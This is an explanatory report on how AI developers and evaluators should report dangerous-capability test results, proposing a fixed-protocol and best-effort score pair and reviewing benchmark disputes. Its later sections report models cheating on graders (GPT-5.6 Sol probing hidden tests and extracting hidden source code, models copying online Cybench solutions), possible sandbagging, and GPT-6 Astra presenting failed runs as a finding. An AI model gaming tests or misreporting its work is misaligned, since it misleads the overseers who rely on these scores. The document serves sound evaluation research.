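A best-effort score of 48 per cent doesn't show whether evaluators tried two setups or two hundred. SPEC doesn't require testers to publish how many settings they tried, but AI evaluators need to, because luck affects their scores much more. They can start from STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard.

### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should publish about tests of whether its model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A developer gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The points measure only how well the developer describes its tests, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks.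 The first version covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

Three of the criteria deal with elicitation.

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any of them is the released one, and whether each had its full safeguards | If they didn't test the released version, an estimate of how much its abilities differ |
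| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the evaluators tried to get past them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results |
| Methods | A brief account of prompts, sampling, tools, scaffold and any further training | Details of how they designed the prompts, what data they trained on, the token or time limits and the sampling settings |

The first two items matter because switching safeguards off doesn't always raise a score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. They suspect that the training used to remove a model's refusals can also damage its abilities.

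STREAM also has a criterion for results under different test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an invented model:

| Setup | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
| Better scaffold | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% |
| Better scaffold, larger budget, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |

This is close to a two-tier report, but two things change between the second row and the third, so readers can't tell which produced the extra 11.1 points. The gain from the better scaffold may also be due to chance. If the first two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.65² + 2.40²), or about 3.6 points, and the gain would be 5.3 points plus or minus 7.0. But both setups answered the same questions, so the evaluators could probably get a narrower range by comparing them question by question.

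A developer can get full credit without publishing such a table by stating that it tested only one setup and explaining why. The elicitation items also don't cover how many setups the evaluators tried, or whether they kept the scored tasks out of the tuning. In STREAM's sample text, the evaluators refine their methods on "a representative subset of items", and it isn't clear whether those items also count towards the final score.

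### A form for both scores

The form below adds the missing fields. It shows made-up numbers for an invented model, Heron 2, on CyberFixed, the example hacking test from earlier.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 2, snapshot of 3 November; the released version scored 1 point lower on the development tasks |
| Safeguards | Off for both scores; 4 refusals in 600 fixed-protocol runs, none in the best-effort runs |
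| Protocol version | CyberFixed 1.0.0, no exceptions |
| Fixed-protocol score | 33% (23–43%); 31% and 35% in the two scaffolds |
| Person imitated | Skilled attacker |
| Best-effort budget | 50 million tokens per run, $9,000 of computing and 160 working hours |
| Best-effort methods | New scaffold with a debugger, reasoning kept between steps; no added information about the tasks |
| Development and held-out tasks | 20 and 60; the tuning team had not seen the 60 |
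| Setups tried | 10; the chosen one scored 57% on the development tasks |
| Failures repaired | 9 of 300 runs, in which the scaffold cut off the instructions; 6 succeeded when rerun |
| Best-effort score | 48% (38–58%); 46% without repairs |
| Gap between the scores | 15 points (9–21) |
| Training check | 50% after training on three worked solutions |
| Signs of test awareness | Model mentioned a possible test in 190 of 300 runs |
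| Known ways to improve | More tokens, since 42 of 300 runs hit the limit |
| Score that would cause concern | 60%, set before testing |
| Evaluators and access | Outside company on a fixed fee; 20 working days, with permission to train the model |
| Details withheld | Scaffold code and two prompts, held by a government institute |

Evaluators should report the number of setups they tried alongside the development score. Heron 2 scored 57 per cent on the development tasks and 48 per cent on the held-out ones, and a reader who knows that the evaluators tried ten setups can see that choosing the best of them may explain the drop.

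A checker also needs a way to confirm the count. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run, and recording the exact version of the code. An outsider with those logs could count the setups and see whether the evaluators ran the held-out tasks more than once. The developer's servers also record each request, so an outside evaluator would struggle to hide a second attempt. A developer that tests its own model controls both sets of records, which is a good reason to have an outsider check them.

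The gap needs its own confidence interval because both scores come from the same 60 tasks. Suppose the difference between the two scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the gap is then 25 / √60, or 3.2 points, which gives the range of 9 to 21. A reader who had only a separate interval for each score and treated the scores as independent would get a range of about 1 to 29 and might conclude that the tuning had almost no effect.

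The Network wants evaluators to report when a model mentions that it may be in a test, but it warns that a model can be aware of this without saying so. Finding no such mentions would therefore be weak evidence that the model was unaware.

If nobody tried to get a best-effort score, its field on the form should read "not attempted". Copying the fixed-protocol score into that field, as SPEC lets testers copy base into peak, could look like proof that a model has no hidden ability.

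The entry about evaluators and access affects how far a reader can trust the other entries. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had.

### What developers disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares three developers' reports against STREAM. The researchers chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed of that spring. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them.

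The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Claude report scored higher than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report scored higher than 5 of 19. The developers left out different information, though. For 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted overall, at least one report included some of what was required, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others.

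None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included a detailed account of elicitation. They also gave no example questions and didn't say what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. So a reader couldn't judge whether a low score came from a weak model or weak testing.

One of their examples shows how a small omission can mislead. OpenAI tested o3 on virology troubleshooting using a format in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the models. A protocol version number would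 have made the difference in format easier to spot.

All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Some of the 2026 reports, which developers call system cards, contain useful parts of a two-tier form. The GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI, 2026) has a dated list of changes. In September, OpenAI recorded there that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Dangerous-capability tests need the same record whenever their protocol changes.

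OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. That is a best-effort claim, and a reader would want to know which tools and how much access. But the missing detail does less harm when the developer has already concluded that its model is dangerous. Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level. It made the announcement the day after reaching that conclusion, and delaying it until a complete form was ready would have been a mistake.

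Elicitation details matter more when a developer concludes that its model is below a threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2, for models that could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. If a better scaffold or a few days of further training could change such a close judgement, readers need to know whether anyone tried them.

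The Mythos 5 card also cites outside testing by METR that agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research. This testing supports that part of the card but doesn't show whether the biological tests were thorough.

### Keeping dangerous methods out of the public report

Developers have a serious reason to withhold some of this. Publishing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or training examples that make it better at hacking, would save attackers the work the evaluators did. Reed and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the three reports said so little about elicitation. They also suggest that the methods may be commercially valuable.

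NTI (2026) describes a working group on biological evaluations whose members will not share benchmark content, evaluation data or private system configurations even with each other. They also will not develop guidance on using particular models to solve laboratory problems.

McCaslin and colleagues propose letting a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body makes a statement about them in the report. Developers would then publish a summary and put the rest in a restricted annex.

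Most fields in the Heron 2 form could stay public. An attacker learns very little from the number of setups, the division of the tasks, the number of repairs or the confidence intervals. The scaffold's code, the successful jailbreaks and the training data may belong in the annex. The public summary can describe these by type and cost, for example "further training on 400 solved exercises, about $3,000". Attackers would learn from this that training works, but researchers have already published that several times. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing example questions with the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, hidden.

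Developers could also use the annex to hide poor work. If a developer withholds its methods for security reasons, the public can't tell how many it tried or whether they were any good. The independent body should therefore state what it read, whether the methods match the public description and whether it reran anything. For Heron 2, running the final setup once on each of the 60 held-out tasks would cost about $600. The standard error would be at most 6.5 points, so this check would probably expose a score that was wrong by 20 points but not one that was wrong by 5.

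A bare assurance from the developer is worth much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This may have helped METR interpret its findings, but OpenAI had not shared the numbers behind its assurance.

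Developers, outside evaluators and government agencies will probably never all disclose the same information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, points out that they have different roles and interests, so their disclosure norms differ too. They could still use the same list of fields and mark the ones they withhold.

### What access outside testers need

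Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3. The last column of this table applies their levels to the two scores.

| Level | Access to the model | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers, in some cases with the model's reasoning shown or its safeguards off | Run the fixed protocol; tune prompts, tools and scaffolds |
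| AL2 | Also train it on their own data and see some of its internal activity | Run the training check for sandbagging; imitate a thief who retrains the model |
| AL3 | Also see and change all of its internal activity | Use methods that recover hidden abilities by editing that activity |

The levels also specify what information the developer shares. At AL1, the developer makes only general statements about its own test results. At AL2, it describes its methods and gives confidence intervals, and at AL3 it hands over full reports and transcripts. Someone checking only a developer's best-effort score may need the transcripts more than access to the model's internal activity, because the transcripts show which failures the developer repaired and why.

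Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for models with a large jump in ability. They suggest AL3 in some cases, including when the decision to release a model depends on the results. By that standard, AL3 would be appropriate when a model's best-effort score is just below a threshold.

Time can be as limiting as access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run an existing fixed protocol, but it is rarely enough for a good best-effort score, since Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build new scaffolds or rerun failed tests. During a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the form needs an estimate of the difference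 between the tested and released versions.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Testers who can train a model may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and some technical outputs can reveal the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and logging their activity.

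### Whether the testers are independent

By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make sure the results would be useful. That month, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter which says that evaluators should control what they publish and that no AI company should own them or pay them according to what they find. The signatories also want companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree.

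Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's earlier standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it. He also argues that the standard can't deal with evaluators' need for future access. An evaluator who expects to need the company's permission again next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even if nobody mentions it.

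Better disclosure could close the gap over job offers, but it wouldn't remove the pressure over future access. That would require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, or a legal right of access. SPEC has less of this problem because a vendor's competitors check its results.

### Who could enforce the rules

SPEC can bind the companies that license its benchmarks to its rules, and it can mark a published result as non-compliant. An organisation that owns a private AI test could do something similar by running it only for developers who agree to publish both scores. But developers can write their own tests, and one whose model is close to a threshold may be content to be left out of another organisation's results.

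Government institutes have the expertise to check results and could hold the restricted annexes. The Network to which many of them belong has so far issued guidance, not rules. Expert groups are also trying to agree on good practice. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that Evals-Consensus published guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see how the others responded. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a literature review that was feeding into a Delphi process on evaluation standards. The Evals-Consensus guidance covers building, documenting and reporting AI evaluations in general. Agreement on these general practices is useful, but it won't settle how much to publish about a test for biological weapons.

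The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act now lets it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds more specific duties, such as giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice. According to the Network, the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning their results should hold in real conditions. A fixed-protocol score would be good evidence of reproducibility, and a best-effort score from a test that imitates a realistic attacker would help with external validity. The Commission could therefore ask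 for both scores without adding a new principle.

Other governments may follow. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Until such laws exist, an institute or a university could grade each system card against the form and publish the grades. Reed and colleagues needed only three people to do this for three reports. The grader would need no legal power to publicly mark a card "incomplete", just as SPEC needed none to put its warning on the Intel results.

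### Should the fixed-protocol score be compulsory?

An AI company that wants to show its model is good at finding security flaws might advertise only its best-effort score, as computer vendors once did with peak scores. A developer that publishes any score on a dangerous capability should therefore have to publish the fixed-protocol score too, if an accepted protocol exists. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can repeat much of the fixed-protocol test, at least with the model's safeguards on.

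Small developers can fairly object to the cost, but they could make fewer attempts at each task and report the wider confidence interval. A harder objection to answer is that officials will treat the fixed score as the model's true ability because it is the official one. If they do, a compulsory score that is too low could do more harm than having no score.

For that reason, the best-effort score should also be compulsory whenever a developer relies on test results to claim that its model is below a threshold. SPEC can leave peak optional because vendors want high scores, whereas a developer making this claim may gain from a low one. If the developer already accepts that its model is over the highest threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, it needs a best-effort score less, and its effort is better spent on safeguards.

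It would be premature to require a fixed score for some abilities. When experts have to judge long, open-ended work by hand, evaluators may not yet have a protocol that gives stable results, and a legal duty could lock in a bad one. The developer should then write "no accepted protocol" in place of the fixed score and still report its best-effort result.

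## Judging a capability claim from the two scores

A published score can mislead for at least five reasons. The testers may have tuned their setup to the test, published only the best of several results, or used a model that customers can't get. The model may have seen the answers before or tricked the grading software. All five have come up in disputes since 2023. Publishing a fixed-protocol score beside a best-effort score would have settled some of those disputes, but not most.

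### Gemini Ultra on MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on subjects from law to physics. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, its main comparison listed scores of 90.0 per cent for the new model and 86.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. But GPT-4 had answered each question once, after seeing five solved examples, while Gemini had worked through each question 32 times.

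Google combined Gemini's 32 attempts using a method called uncertainty routing. If enough of the answers agree, the most common one counts. Otherwise, the answer that counts is the one the model gives when it picks the most likely token at every step. Google set the required level of agreement for each model using validation questions. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also compares the two models method by method.

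| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 answers with uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

With 14,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the models are tied on single answers. GPT-4 leads with simple voting and Gemini with routing.

Reporting two scores for each model would have exposed this problem. Gemini and GPT-4 would have tied on the fixed-protocol score, based on single answers, and Gemini would have led by 2.7 points instead of 3.6 on the best-effort score. Even that smaller lead may reflect unequal effort. Routing raised Gemini's score by 5 points over simple voting but didn't raise GPT-4's. Google developed the method while working on Gemini, and probably didn't look as hard for one that suited GPT-4.

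Readers can't explain a gap between two scores for the same model if testers don't publish their settings. Anthropic reported 65 per cent for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, got an average of 55 per cent, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't tell which ones, because testers often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

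### o3 before and after its release

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it the following April. Independent testers got much lower scores from the released model.

| Test | December announcement | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25% | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, less computing | 75.7% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computing | 87.5% | 53% |

The main cause was that OpenAI had released a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed this and said that customers could use less computing power than the preview had used. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat and other products.

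ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* had given two scores for the preview from the start, 75.7 per cent within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Readers therefore had something close to a two-tier report and could see how much the extra computing helped. They couldn't tell from it that customers would get much less, because both scores were for a model that OpenAI didn't release.

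ARC Prize found the difference by testing the released model. AI developers need a counterpart to SPEC's rule for correcting pre-release results. The preview's score would still matter for safety, because a developer has to protect its strongest internal model from theft whether or not it sells that model.

The retest also shows how missing answers can distort a score. At its highest reasoning setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82 per cent of those answers were right. Its score across all 100 tasks is about 30 per cent if the missing answers count as failures, and would have been about 93 per cent if they had all been right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because too few answers came back. It also noted that earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, so the 82 per cent probably overstates the model's ability.

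The FrontierMath gap is harder to explain. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dates Epoch AI's results to 18 April, and Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, contrasts Epoch AI's 10 per cent with OpenAI's claim of 25 per cent. Both the model and the set of problems had changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's explanation that an earlier version had 180 problems and a later one 290. This probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because if the later version kept all 180 problems, the preview, which solved 45 of them, would score at least 15.5 per cent on the 290.

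Some readers also suspected a leak. OpenAI had sponsored FrontierMath, and Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't know about the sponsorship. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI had kept a separate set private. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check from the 25 per cent score alone. A score on the private set would have helped them, unlike a second score on the same problems.

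Headline figures like this one can influence officials before anyone has checked them. An employee of the European AI Office recalled being "really freaked out" by the 25 per cent figure, but later concluded that people had read too much into it. The employee was writing in a personal capacity, in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64 per cent of the time.

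In April 2025, Meta announced that an experimental chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

LMArena let a few companies test models privately and publish only the score they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed models there in the month before it launched Llama 4, plus another 16 on LMArena's image leaderboard.

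To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of nearly 11. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality too, so its advantage may have been larger. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

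Reporting both base and peak scores wouldn't have revealed this. LMArena shows every model to the same visitors in the same way, so its score is already close to a fixed-protocol score. Meta had adapted the model itself for chat, which a stable testing procedure can't reveal. Readers needed to know how many versions Meta had tried and whether the listed one was the one they could download.

Singh and colleagues propose that LMArena publish a permanent score for every model it tests, including private ones, and limit each company to perhaps three private models at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the outcome. SPEC's system also depends on competitors who have a reason to look for problems.

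Companies can also improve their scores by training on prompts that visitors typed into LMArena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this material in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Like a leak of the exact test questions, such training would raise scores in both tiers without making the model much more useful elsewhere.

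### Cheating and leaked answers in safety tests

The clearest case from 2026 is METR's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was meant to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, Sol submitted unfinished answers to find out what the hidden tests were checking. In another run, it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

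METR's usual rule counts detected cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. When detected cheating was counted as success, the estimate went beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable.

A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting every such run as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. In a hacking test, though, finding hidden source code is itself evidence of a relevant skill. The evaluators could close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Until then, they should publish both figures.

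A best-effort tier might make the problem worse, because a larger budget and better tools give a model more opportunities to find a flaw in the test. If the fixed-protocol score were 30 per cent and the best-effort score 45, a reader might attribute all 15 points to good elicitation when some came from cheating. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out. AISI reviews them by hand before it publishes a capability score, and says that, to its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its reported results.

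A model with internet access can also look up the answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than any other model in AISI's hacking tests. NIST found earlier cases on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, where GPT-5 in three runs and o3 in one found a published solution online and used it. Each task wrongly counted as solved adds 2.5 percentage points to a Cybench score from single attempts.

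Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't help if it saw the answers during training. Evaluators can look for signs of this by comparing scores on public and private tasks. About 15 per cent of METR's time-horizon tasks are public. Leaving them out makes little difference for most models, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40 per cent, according to a summary of the analysis, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The drop came from the model's high scores on one group of AI research tasks. Those scores could be a sign of leaked answers, or Opus may be unusually good at that kind of work.

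### Which causes the two scores reveal

| Cause | Example | Would two tiers reveal it? | What else evaluators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the test | Gemini Ultra | Yes, if every model has both scores | Published settings and tuning effort |
| Selective reporting | Llama 4's private variants | No, if testers select in both tiers | A record of every version and run |
| Unreleased model | o3 preview | No | A retest of the released version |
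| Leaked test items | Solutions to Cybench tasks | No, because both scores may rise | Private tasks and limits on internet access |
| Cheating on the grader | GPT-5.6 Sol | No, and it may look like good elicitation | Transcript review and reruns |

The two tiers expose tuning well because they differ in how much tuning they allow. The other causes can raise both scores, as Intel's compiler did on SPEC's XML program. The form for Heron 2 covers some of them, with fields for the model version and the number of setups tried. It should also have a field for the number of runs with suspected cheating and the score under each way of counting those runs.

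A gap between the two scores can have several causes at once. The Llama 4 result involved both selective reporting and an unreleased model. The o3 preview differed from the product in its training and computing power, and may have been tested on different problems. A reader who knows only the two totals can't tell how much of the gap each cause explains.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, some of the same practices can also make a score too low. A developer could test 27 variants and publish the weakest one's score, submit an early version and release a stronger one, or dismiss real successes as cheating. Records of every run and a retest of the released model would help against these practices too.

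### Two models near a threshold

Suppose evaluators have followed all these rules. In each tier, they run models A and B once on each of the same 100 held-out hacking tasks. They must apply stronger safeguards to any model whose true success rate is at least 50 per cent. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Fixed protocol | Best effort | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 31% (22–40%) | 47% (37–57%) | 16 points |
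| Model B | 35% (26–44%) | 42% (32–52%) | 7 points |

The fixed-protocol scores don't show which model is better. B solved four more tasks than A, but if the scores were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from −9 to 17 points. Comparing the models task by task would usually narrow this range, but here it couldn't establish which is better. The evidence for B would be strongest if it had solved all 31 of the tasks A solved and four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, the same model would solve all four of the tasks on which they differed one time in eight.

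The best-effort scores also do not show that either model is below the threshold. A's score of 47 per cent has a standard error of √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100), or about 5 points. Its interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 37 to 57 per cent, so the 50 per cent threshold is well inside it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would score 47 or less on 100 tasks about 31 per cent of the time, and 42 or less, as B did, about 7 per cent of the time.

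More tasks would help, but the evaluators would need about 1,060 to distinguish a score of 47 per cent from 50 with 95 per cent confidence. With 100 tasks, a model would have to score 40 per cent or less for its confidence interval to lie wholly below 50. Even then, the result would apply only to the setup the evaluators tested, because a best-effort score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

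The evaluators still have to decide, so they need to weigh the two possible mistakes. Suppose leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do ten times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. They should apply the safeguards if the chance that the model is over the threshold is more than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If they treated every success rate as equally likely before the test, that chance would be about 27 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B.

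On these figures, A needs the safeguards and B doesn't. But B's result depends on how thoroughly the evaluators tuned it. If a little more tuning would raise B's score by 3 points, its chance of being over the threshold would be about 16 per cent, and it would need the safeguards too. Before clearing B, the evaluators should check whether they worked as hard on it as on A. If they didn't, they should tune B further and test it on new tasks, because a second run on the same 100 would give it another chance at a lucky score.

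### Reading the gap

Chance alone might explain why A's score rose by 16 points and B's by 7, so the difference doesn't establish that A has more hidden ability. Suppose tuning let A solve 22 new tasks but made it fail 6 it had solved before, while B gained 14 and lost 7. The 95 per cent intervals would then overlap a good deal, at about 6 to 26 points for A's gap and −2 to 16 for B's.

The fixed protocol may also suit A badly. If 18 of A's 100 fixed-protocol runs ended because the scaffold rejected its commands, and only 2 of B's did, much of A's gain may come from repairing the interface. A tight token limit could have a similar effect if A needs more tokens than B. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*, the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, probably understated what the models could do. Later tests improved on this,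 but the best scores at the time were still below 5 per cent. Fixing a poor protocol may therefore reveal little extra ability.

Unequal effort is another possible cause. Evaluators who spend 160 hours tuning A's setup and 20 tuning B's will probably find more improvements for A. To check for this, they can run each model on the development tasks in the setup tuned for the other. If B improves in A's setup, they hadn't finished tuning B. If both models do best in their own setups, unequal effort is a less likely explanation, though there may be a better setup that the evaluators didn't try.

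A small gap between the base and peak scores isn't necessarily reassuring. It could mean that the fixed protocol already draws out most of the model's ability, that the tuning team gave up early, or that the model is sandbagging in both evaluations.

### What an honest pair of scores leaves out

Even two accurate scores describe only the tasks in the test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. But Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and its staff graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 scored about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

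Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in an earlier round in October, a score of 65 per cent meant that the work met 65 per cent of the requirements on the list used to judge an employee's work. It didn't mean that the model finished 65 per cent of the tasks, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that round. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements.

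In October, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark that supplies a finished experimental design wouldn't test whether a model can avoid this kind of error.

Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 per cent. By November, the newer Claude model scored 17 points higher, while the newer GPT model scored the same as its predecessor. If Epoch AI used comparable tasks in both rounds, OpenAI's model had improved on the index but not at this work.

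Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suggests a possible reason, which is that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and this may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with a model doing well on benchmarks and less well when people judge its work.

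The index can also conceal differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, at 166 to 164, but 3 points behind on software engineering, at 164 to 167. Someone worried about cyberattacks would probably learn more from the software figures than from the index. Evaluators should likewise report both tiers for each type of task, because one model may be better at finding flaws and another at moving through a network unnoticed.

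A real attack also involves work that is hard to grade automatically, such as choosing a target, noticing when a plan is failing and deciding whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. Two models could have identical fixed-protocol and best-effort scores on tasks with a hidden string to find, yet differ considerably in how much they would help with this other work. Epoch AI's results are about designing charts, so they don't show which model would be more dangerous. To find out, evaluators would need some long, open-ended attack exercises with expert judges, and they could run far fewer of these than automatically graded tasks.
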